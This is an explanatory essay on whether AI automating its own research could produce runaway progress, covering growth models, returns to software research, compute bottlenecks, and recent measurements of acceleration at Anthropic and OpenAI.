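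Only a limited amount of research can usefully happen in parallel at any moment. Better tools can raise that limit, such as a simulator that tests many factory designs at once or software that coordinates teams of agents. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how fast those tools improve. If they keep pace with the number of AI researchers, the usual runaway condition still holds. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion is slower too. If they lag far enough behind, automation raises the growth rate once but doesn't make it accelerate indefinitely.

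Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and finding where extra agents mostly repeat one another's work. Few researchers have studied this, so the models' results for very large AI workforces depend mainly on an assumption.

Li and colleagues also calculate that a company could turn a singularity into exponential growth by moving a growing share of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. With the same illustrative returns as before, it would move 47% of them by the time AI is ten times as capable as today, and 85% by the time it is a thousand times as capable. Moving a constant share would only delay the singularity.

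### No agreed scale for intelligence

The most serious gap in the models is that nobody knows how to measure *A* if it represents intelligence. Researchers disagree about which abilities count and how much weight each should have. Even if they agreed on a ranking of every AI system, they would still have to decide how far apart the systems are.

The systems in the squaring example scored 2, 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Counting doublings instead gives scores of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and taking the base-2 logarithm of those gives 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Progress is faster than exponential on the first scale, exponential on the second and linear on the third, although the systems are the same. "Accelerating" and "diminishing returns" therefore mean little until researchers specify the scale.

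Whether a singularity occurs depends less on this choice of scale. If a quantity reaches infinity on some date, so does its logarithm, and Ord shows that the conditions for a singularity are the same on both scales. This partly answers Chalmers's worry that an argument for an explosion might work on one scale and fail on another.

A singularity could really happen and still be unremarkable if the same performance has a maximum when measured on another scale. An AI that fails at one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per failure, and an AI that fails at one in 1,000 completes about 1,000. If the first AI stops failing altogether, its number of tasks per failure becomes infinite, but its success rate rises only from 99% to 100%.

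METR's time horizon has a similar weakness. An AI with an infinite horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in METR's collection, however long. It could still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas, and another AI might do the same tasks with far less compute. Effective compute has no maximum, but more of it may not help much with work whose quality we can't test automatically.

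Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring efficiency instead of intelligence. Tadepalli notes that the technology level in these equations has no natural units, so researchers can't estimate *λ* or *β* separately from data. But they can compare how quickly the compute needed for a fixed result falls with how quickly research effort grows. The ratio of those two rates shows whether the runaway condition holds for efficiency, but not whether the AI researchers themselves are becoming more intelligent.

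## Estimates from past data: harder ideas and scarce compute

Economists compared technological progress with the effort behind it long before anyone did so for AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 1,000 researchers improve a product by 10% a year, and the same 10% later takes 2,000, research productivity has halved.

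### Harder ideas in older industries

For decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity had therefore fallen by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years. In a 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues estimated that productivity fell by about 5% a year in research on crop yields and at a similar rate in research on cancer and heart disease. Across a large sample of US companies, the decline averaged around 10% a year.

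People might escape these diminishing returns by inventing new kinds of products, as when electric power followed steam. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole US economy. They found that since the 1930s, research effort had grown 23-fold while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41.

This doesn't show that AI's feedback loop would slow down, because in the software loop the number of AI researchers grows as the technology improves. Runaway growth is possible only if the ratio from the mathematical models, doublings of the technology per doubling of research effort, is above 1.

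Chips do very well on that measure. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, a ratio of roughly 5. Thorstad used the same history as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, because ideas got much harder to find. But progress would still have sped up if every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of researchers. The result is the opposite for the US economy as a whole, where productivity grew more slowly than research effort. Because the results differ this much between fields, an estimate for AI has to use data on AI.

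### Returns to research in AI software

Eth and Davidson made this comparison in 2025, using rates of software progress from several areas of machine learning and computer science and measuring effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts the ratio above 1. On this view, the first AI able to do all AI research might produce much better AI within months, without any new chips.

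But both rates are uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. They also cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year. The ratio is the logarithm of the yearly gain in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. The table shows this ratio for several of the estimates.

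| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Ratio if effort doubles yearly | Ratio if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, leading models | 2.5-fold | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| All stages of training, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Estimates of the ratio range from 0.4 to 3.3, so the conclusion about whether growth runs away depends largely on which data are used. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that efficiency estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, although nearly all the estimates indicate fast progress. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find a substantial probability that the ratio is above 1 in computer vision, reinforcement learning and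 language models, but they consider the evidence weak.

Effort is no easier to measure, because researchers in one area of software borrow ideas from others. Counting only the researchers in that area makes their work look more productive than it was. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* notes that progress elsewhere can make the simple model overstate the case for runaway growth. The paper also covers computer chess, one of the few areas of software with frequent data.

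More recently, in November, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last, according to *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026). They concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. As with transistors, that makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Even an accurate ratio from the past would need adjusting for a company that has automated its research but can't get more chips. The ratio may be too low, because better algorithms can make AI researchers more intelligent as well as reduce the computing power they need. But it may also be too high, for two reasons. Companies gained chips at the same time as staff, so some of the progress credited to researchers came from running more experiments. Larger computers also let researchers try methods that only work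 at large scale, and the easy discoveries of this kind would stop if computing power stopped growing.

Eth and Davidson treat the fixed supply of chips as one of two major obstacles, along with the months it takes to train a new model. They say that both will slow progress, but that plausible workarounds might still allow an intelligence explosion. For example, better algorithms have reduced the compute that experiments need in the past, so the same chips might run more and more of them.

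### Combining labour and compute

The compute objection is that AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company already uses all its chips for experiments, extra researchers can choose experiments more carefully but can't run more of them. How much they help depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

Economists often describe such cases with a constant-elasticity formula:

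*F = (a × K^s + (1 − a) × L^s)^(1/s)*, where *s = (σ − 1)/σ*

*F* is the total research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is labour, and *a* is the weight given to compute. The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. They are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. Complements are like bicycles and cyclists, in that more of one is of limited use without the other.

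Suppose that compute and labour both start at 1 and have equal weights, and that *σ* is 0.5. Then *s* is −1 and the formula becomes

*F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)*

With ten times the labour and the same compute, research effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times as large. Unlimited labour removes the second term, but effort only doubles.

When *σ* is exactly 1, the formula takes the simpler Cobb–Douglas form, *F = K^(1−b) × L^b*. If *b* is 0.55, ten times the labour gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5 times the effort. Effort has no ceiling, but it grows by a smaller factor than labour does. The table compares these cases with two more extreme ones, assuming progress is proportional to research effort.

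| Elasticity | Progress with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5, equal weights | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1, labour exponent 0.55 | 3.5 | 45 | unlimited |
| 2.58, equal weights | 4.6 | 330 | unlimited |

A moderate need for compute can stop runaway growth even without a ceiling. In the earlier example, the penalty for duplicated work was 0.8 and the penalty for harder ideas was 0.6, so progress accelerated. With a Cobb–Douglas exponent of 0.55, the 0.8 falls to 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, which is less than 0.6, so progress slows.

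However, the ceiling can be high. If *σ* is 0.5 but compute has a weight of only 0.1, unlimited labour makes research ten times as fast. That limit rules out a mathematical singularity, but it would still allow ten years of progress in one.

### What four companies' spending shows

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* from the behaviour of AI companies. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can replace people with chips will buy more chips for each employee. A 10% relative rise in wages should increase compute per employee by about 28% if *σ* is 2.58, and leave it unchanged if *σ* is zero.

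Whitfill and Wu's data cover OpenAI from 2016, DeepMind from 2014, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. There is one observation per company per year, for a total of 27. They combined headcounts and wages with GPU rental prices and estimates of the compute used to train each company's models. They assumed that AI did none of the research during this period.

Measuring compute as the number of calculations gives an elasticity of substitution between compute and labour of 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. Measuring it instead as the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its leading model gives an estimate of −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

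The results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the size of an experiment grew. If calculations become ten times cheaper but a leading model needs 100 times as many of them, a full-size experiment costs ten times as much as before. Meanwhile, the companies were spending a growing share of their money on compute. When compute is measured in calculations, they were buying more of something that had become cheaper, as they would if it could replace labour. But full-size experiments had become more expensive, so by that measure the increased spending suggests that the companies couldn't do without them.

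Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. Allowing for the size of the leading model changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if the simple count of calculations were the right measure. But the data for the other version are worse. They had no direct figures for experiment compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of full-size experiments constant, so the estimate mostly reflects changes in headcount.

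The one-third figure may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs, a ratio of nine to one. The error would affect the elasticity only if the ratio changed over the years.

Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks support their original results. Using only data from DeepMind, which has the best wage data, they found elasticities of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the higher estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but it is below 1, where a software explosion is implausible in their model.

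### Experiments that could settle the question

The choice between the two versions depends largely on whether companies need experiments close to the size of their leading models. If a test at a thousandth of the size is just as informative, a company can run 1,000 tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, that advantage speeds up research but doesn't change whether runaway growth occurs, because it is the same at every stage. To change that, the advantage would have to grow over time, for example because AI became better than people at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones.

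The same distinction applies to Eth and Davidson's suggestion that better algorithms could reduce the compute each experiment needs. They would if researchers kept testing models of the same ability. But if each experiment has to resemble the latest leading model, better algorithms improve that model as much as they improve the experiment, so the company can't run more full-size tests than before.

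Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive with people, so a company could use AI agents instead. It could also ask managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Asking how much twice the labour would speed up progress may not reveal much about *σ*. With equal weights, progress would be 1.33 times as fast if *σ* is 0.5 and 1.47 times as fast if it is 2.58. Few managers could tell these speeds apart, and METR's trials showed how badly people judge their own speed. With ten times the labour, progress would be 1.8 or 4.6 times as fast, which is a much easier difference to detect. Companies can't easily hire ten times as many people for a test, but they can run ten times as many agents on a fixed number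 of chips.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small experiments are less useful if a method's benefit depends on the size of the model. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) judged this dependence negligible and left it out of its main results. It estimated that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this gain came from. They took a small transformer, replaced its modern parts with older ones, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same quality. Most of the modern parts made less than a twofold difference. Together with the switch to the transformer itself, they made training 7.9 times as efficient, although multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7. Even after adding other improvements from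 published research, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models.

They then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of quality, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the amounts of compute developers used in 2023 and estimated that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers had become a 352-fold improvement.

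A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more training data added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. The two scale-dependent changes and the smaller ones together account for a gain of about 3,360-fold. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that gain if every doubling counts equally.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, far fewer than any leading model, so the extrapolation is long. It also doesn't explain the full 22,000-fold gain, though that estimate may be about ten times too high. But the comparison shows that the benefit of at least one major invention grew with scale, and that researchers can credit algorithms with gains that also required more compute.

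*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if progress depends on scale, the same new algorithms may bring much larger gains to a company with more compute. This matters for a loop in which AI improves its own software on a fixed supply of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals training compute times either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 does nothing until the company gets more chips.

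It also becomes harder to discover methods through small experiments, since a search may discard one that would have worked well at a larger scale. For example, researchers in an influential 2020 study recommended that developers put most of their extra compute into larger models. Later researchers found that model size and data should grow together, and traced the earlier error partly to the small models used in the 2020 experiments.

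But Gundlach and colleagues used small models to detect the transformer's growing advantage, by testing several sizes and looking at the trend. An automated search could do the same. This would take more compute than testing each idea once at a single size, as Karpathy's agent did in five-minute runs, but much less than training a leading model for each idea. A trend could still change at sizes nobody has tested.

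### Naam's estimate of the loop's strength

Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, argued in September that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He bases his picture of the loop on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which multiplies three quantities:

- How much efficiency rises with research effort. They set this at 1, because both seemed to be tripling each year.
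- How much AI capability rises with efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.
- How much research effort rises with capability. Nobody has measured this directly.

The loop sustains itself if the product is at least 1, which requires each point on the index to increase research effort by about 15%. Doubling efficiency then adds 4.5 points to the index, and those points roughly double research effort, which doubles efficiency again.

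Cunningham and colleagues put the real productivity gain at no more than about 9% per index point. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. In a survey about another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency leads to a further gain of just under 50%, then one of about 25%, and the gains keep shrinking toward zero.

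Naam's range implies a weaker loop, in which a doubling leads to a further gain of only 7–15%. That is plausible if employees overestimate their speed and if research also needs chips. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With a Cobb–Douglas exponent of 0.55 on labour, doubling labour increases research effort by only 46%. The loop would then need to be about 6.5 times stronger over the same 16 points.

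Other reasonable values change the result. If efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required increase in effort falls from 15% to about 7% a point, and the estimated 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have recently grown much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort is growing faster than the model assumes, each unit of effort is producing less progress, and the loop is weaker.

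The model also leaves out the revenue from better AI, which pays for more chips and strengthens the feedback. Naam acknowledges that better data are needed and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He saw no sign that progress was accelerating, but he wrote before METR and OpenAI published their measurements in November 2026.

The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising. If AI barely helped at first and then doubled research effort over the last four of the 16 points, the average over the whole period would be only about 4% a point. The average over the last four would be 19%, enough for the loop to sustain itself.

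## Measurements of acceleration inside AI companies

Two months after Naam's essay, METR and OpenAI published measurements from inside AI companies. Both sets suggest that models have been improving faster than before.

These measurements cover whole models, unlike the figures for a single kernel or training program. They therefore include every gain from AI, but also the effects of new staff, new chips and changes of strategy, which are hard to separate from AI's contribution.

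### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and analysed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis.

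METR controlled the methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR did not try the unreleased models itself. The benchmark scores of those models were still valuable, because a company can use a model in its own research for months before releasing it, or never release it.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

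The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions matter at least as much, such as how to space tasks on a scale of difficulty. Suppose three successive models solve 60%, 70% and 80% of a set of tasks. Progress was steady if the tasks are evenly spaced, but it sped up if the last 10% solved was much harder than the 10% before it. Benchmark results alone can't show how the tasks are spaced. Under different assumptions, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

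The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes its later progress look faster. But its models now solve most tasks in some benchmarks, which could hide recent progress.

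Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the speedup were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times. Their conclusion doesn't cover open-ended work, where results are harder to grade.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the increase, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and the contributions are additive, AI alone would have raised it to 1.8 times the old level.

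The 80% is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the disagreement. There is much better public evidence that Anthropic has accelerated than that AI is the main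 reason.

Anthropic's own estimate was similar to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy has a threshold at a doubling.

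### From doubled progress to a tenfold labour uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has four steps:

1. She assumes that AI has doubled the growth rate of effective compute.
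2. Cotra assumes that training compute kept growing at its old rate, so compute multipliers had to supply all the extra growth. That means finding multipliers 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.
3. Finding multipliers takes labour and experiment compute. Cotra uses the Cobb–Douglas formula and gives them equal weight, so research speeds up only with the square root of labour. The labour uplift must then be 2² to 3², or about 4 to 9.
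4. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Just to keep the pace doubled, the uplift has to keep growing, so after several months it should be higher than at the start. Cotra guesses about 10.

To see where the 3 in the second step comes from, suppose that chips and methods each used to double effective compute once a year, for two doublings in all. Twice that pace would be four doublings a year. Chips still provide one, so methods have to provide three instead of one. If methods had accounted for two thirds of the earlier growth, they would have to speed up by a factor of 2.5.

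Because the third step involves squaring, the result is very sensitive to the value used in the first. The table shows the results of steps two and three for other values in METR's range, assuming that chips and methods previously contributed equally.

| Overall pace due to AI | Speed of finding multipliers | Labour uplift, before allowing for harder ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
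| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

METR's uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 for the pace therefore implies a labour uplift of about 3 to 25. Cotra says an uplift substantially above or below 10 is plausible.

She also notes that a tenfold uplift would be like each researcher doing everything, including thinking, reading and writing, ten times faster. This differs from having ten times as many staff, who would have to coordinate and would duplicate some of each other's work.

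Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal emoji polls on the company's Slack, they estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work in October, up from about 4 times with Mythos Preview in March.

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence and because people can work much faster without producing proportionately more of value. For example, the technical workers who told METR (2026) that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable also reported working 3 times as fast.

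A uniform definition of uplift would help. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that uplift is fourfold if the company would be equally happy to give up AI in exchange for its technical staff doing four hours of work in every hour. The essay considered a fourfold uplift by that standard very unlikely in the spring. An employee who votes for "12 times" may be thinking of the tasks for which AI is most useful.

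### Objections based on chips and model size

Cotra assumes that labour is the only research input that has departed from its earlier trend. Karthik Tadepalli objects that experiment compute has grown too, and argues that this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

With Cotra's equal weights, finding multipliers three times as fast requires increases in labour and experiment compute that multiply to nine. If experiment compute stayed on its old trend, labour would have to increase ninefold. If the company had three times as much experiment compute as on the old trend, a threefold labour uplift would be enough, and each input would account for half of the acceleration. With still more compute, AI's share would fall below half.

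Growth at the old rate would not have this effect, because the old pace already reflected it. The objection therefore depends on whether experiment compute grew unusually fast. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a company can give its researchers more chips for experiments without enlarging its training runs. METR had internal data on compute when it arrived at 80%, but its reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how it accounted for experiment compute. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI could have raised the pace by nearly half.

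Another possible explanation is that Anthropic trained one unusually large model. Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, reportedly belongs to a larger class than the company's Opus models, and it scored far above the earlier trend. The next Opus model returned to that trend. A larger model can raise a company's scores once even if its research has not sped up.

If a single jump from one large model explained all of the acceleration, the measured acceleration should fade as newer models appear. Suppose a company normally gains 10 points a year and one large model adds another 10. After a year it has gained 20 points, twice the usual amount, but after two years it has gained 30, only 1.5 times the usual. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's estimate instead rose from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent models that Anthropic used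 only internally were included. Mowshowitz accepts that a single jump was a reasonable reading of the public models but thinks the internal ones rule it out.

"Rule out" is a little too strong, since the difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is well within the margin of error and the scores cover only a few models. But the newer scores make a lasting change more likely than a single jump, and METR's finding about training compute also supports this.

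### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published by OpenAI on November 22, argues that AI companies should use pretraining loss to compare their progress and agree on safety standards. As a first step, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's own record of pretraining loss, although it gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

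To measure the loss, a company gives a model a text it has not seen and checks the probability it assigned to each token, a word or piece of a word, that actually came next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model gave the right token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another, its loss over the two would be (0.69 + 1.39)/2 = 1.04. A perfect predictor would score 0. OpenAI calls this loss log-perplexity.

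OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main results. The table also shows each loss as the typical probability (the geometric mean) of the right token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | above 45% |
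| A model that produced major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted one straight line to the losses before a break in February 2026 and another to those after it. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit.

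This is surprising because steady growth in effective compute usually brings smaller and smaller reductions in loss. For example, if each tenfold increase removes a tenth of the remaining loss, a loss of 1 falls to 0.9, then 0.81, then 0.73. For the decline to speed up, effective compute has to grow faster than before, or something else has to change.

### What else could have lowered the loss

The sevenfold faster fall in loss depends heavily on how slow the earlier period was, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's research is seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but mostly through later stages of training and by learning to reason before answering. If the company then moved people and chips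 back to pretraining, the loss would have fallen faster even without help from AI.

Larger models may also account for part of the fall in loss in 2026. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model that OpenAI released in early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. OpenAI could therefore reach a lower loss well before the acceleration by training a larger model. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would help to separate the effects of better methods from those of bigger training runs.

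A company can also improve its score by putting more code into the training data, since the test consists of code. Raschka gives choosing the share of code as an example of the unglamorous work behind pretraining gains. Adding code would help with programming but might do little for other abilities.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz says the published losses may not allow for this. If a new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That would hide more than half of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. An uncorrected change could therefore make progress in the years after GPT-4 look slower than it was, and the later acceleration look sharper. It would not explain the fall within 2026 if the newer models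 share a tokenizer.

Toby Ord, who developed the model with generation times, worries that the whole shape of the curve could be an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small.

Pretraining at OpenAI has probably accelerated, but the company's loss record can't show how much AI contributed. The record is more useful alongside METR's assessment, because the two cover different companies, use different measures, and don't depend on what employees say about their own speed. Mowshowitz has urged Anthropic and Google to publish their losses too. Losses would be hard to compare across companies because of different tokenizers and test data, but each company's trend would still be informative.

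Pachocki associates the model at a loss of 0.76 with OpenAI's advances in mathematics and predicts further transformative abilities at losses between 0.70 and 0.68. Going from 0.76 to that range would take about five to six months at the recent rate, or roughly three years at the rate before 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in response to the graph that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on it.

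Pachocki also wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, like the one it brought in mathematics. These would be inventions in the full sense, and they could compound, because better pretraining improves the model that looks for the next advance. But the prediction comes from a company that benefits from high expectations, and the comparison with mathematics is weak because pretraining methods, unlike proofs, are expensive to test.

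### Why shares of code and research don't convert into speed

Companies also publish figures on how much of their work AI does. In May 2026, AI wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its software, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic reported that by August, AI was doing 26% of the company's AI research with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

These shares show how quickly people have come to delegate work, but the same share can correspond to very different gains in speed. If engineers write as much code as before and AI adds four times as much, AI's share is 80% and total output is five times as high. If AI instead writes 80% of the same total output, its share is also 80%, but the gain is the time the engineers save. Suppose coding used to take half of their time and checking the AI's code takes none. They can then do their old work in 60%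 of the time, which makes them 1.7 times as fast.

The same reasoning applies to research. If AI did 26% of the existing work and left the rest unchanged, researchers would finish 1/0.74 = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be smaller if much of the AI's work consists of experiments that nobody would otherwise have bothered to run. It could also be much larger, because AI helps people with the other 74%. The 26% figure is therefore compatible with a tenfold uplift but doesn't establish one.

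Total output is a better starting point than AI's share of it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person as they had a few years earlier. Anthropic itself calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what it implies for labour uplift. In the simplest version of his model,

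*U = M^β*

where *U* is the uplift, *M* is the increase in code and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With *M* at 8 and *β* at 0.5, the uplift is 2.8, even if AI helps with nothing except code.

Kwa found that this result hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for other research work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers have little use for more code and shift their time to other work. They would then produce eight times as much code only if AI had sped up coding enormously, about 23-fold in one version of the model, which would free a lot of time for other work. If coding is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time on it, and a fivefold speed-up is enough to explain the extra code. The uplift is between 2.7 and 3 in both cases.

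The more serious problem is that a line of code may accomplish less than it used to. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, though the estimate was very imprecise. If AI lengthens Anthropic's code by the same factor, the real increase is 4.4-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. AI also encourages people to write programs they would never have written by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a tool to draw the dependencies between tasks and completely redoing a project's statistics for a single check.

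Kwa estimates an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents, but others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush suggested that the real increase in code, excluding padding and low-value code, might be only about 2.5-fold. The formula would then give an uplift of 1.6.

With an exponent of 0.55 on labour, an uplift of 2.8 would still make research only 1.8 times as fast, and Kwa calculates that a doubling would take an uplift of about 3.5. Cotra's figure for a doubling is much higher because she also accounts for the part of progress that comes from training compute and for ideas becoming harder to find. Kwa's estimate also dates from July, before some of the models that Anthropic's staff were using in October.

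### A higher speed or a rising one

A company whose progress doubles in speed once can look, for about a year, exactly like one whose progress will keep accelerating. METR compared Anthropic's average pace before and after October 2025, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted one line on each side of February 2026. Both methods can detect that progress became faster, but not whether it was still accelerating at the end of the period.

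Cotra considers it a reasonable default to expect compounding, with better models speeding up researchers more. A naive extrapolation would reach superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though the details are redacted.

Her own fourth step shows why the uplift from AI can grow without progress speeding up. If ideas are becoming harder to find, AI has to help more and more just to keep the pace at twice its old level. Even if the staff estimates were accurate, their rise from 4 in March to 12 in October would be compatible with a steady pace. For the pace to keep rising, the uplift has to grow faster than the difficulty of the remaining ideas.

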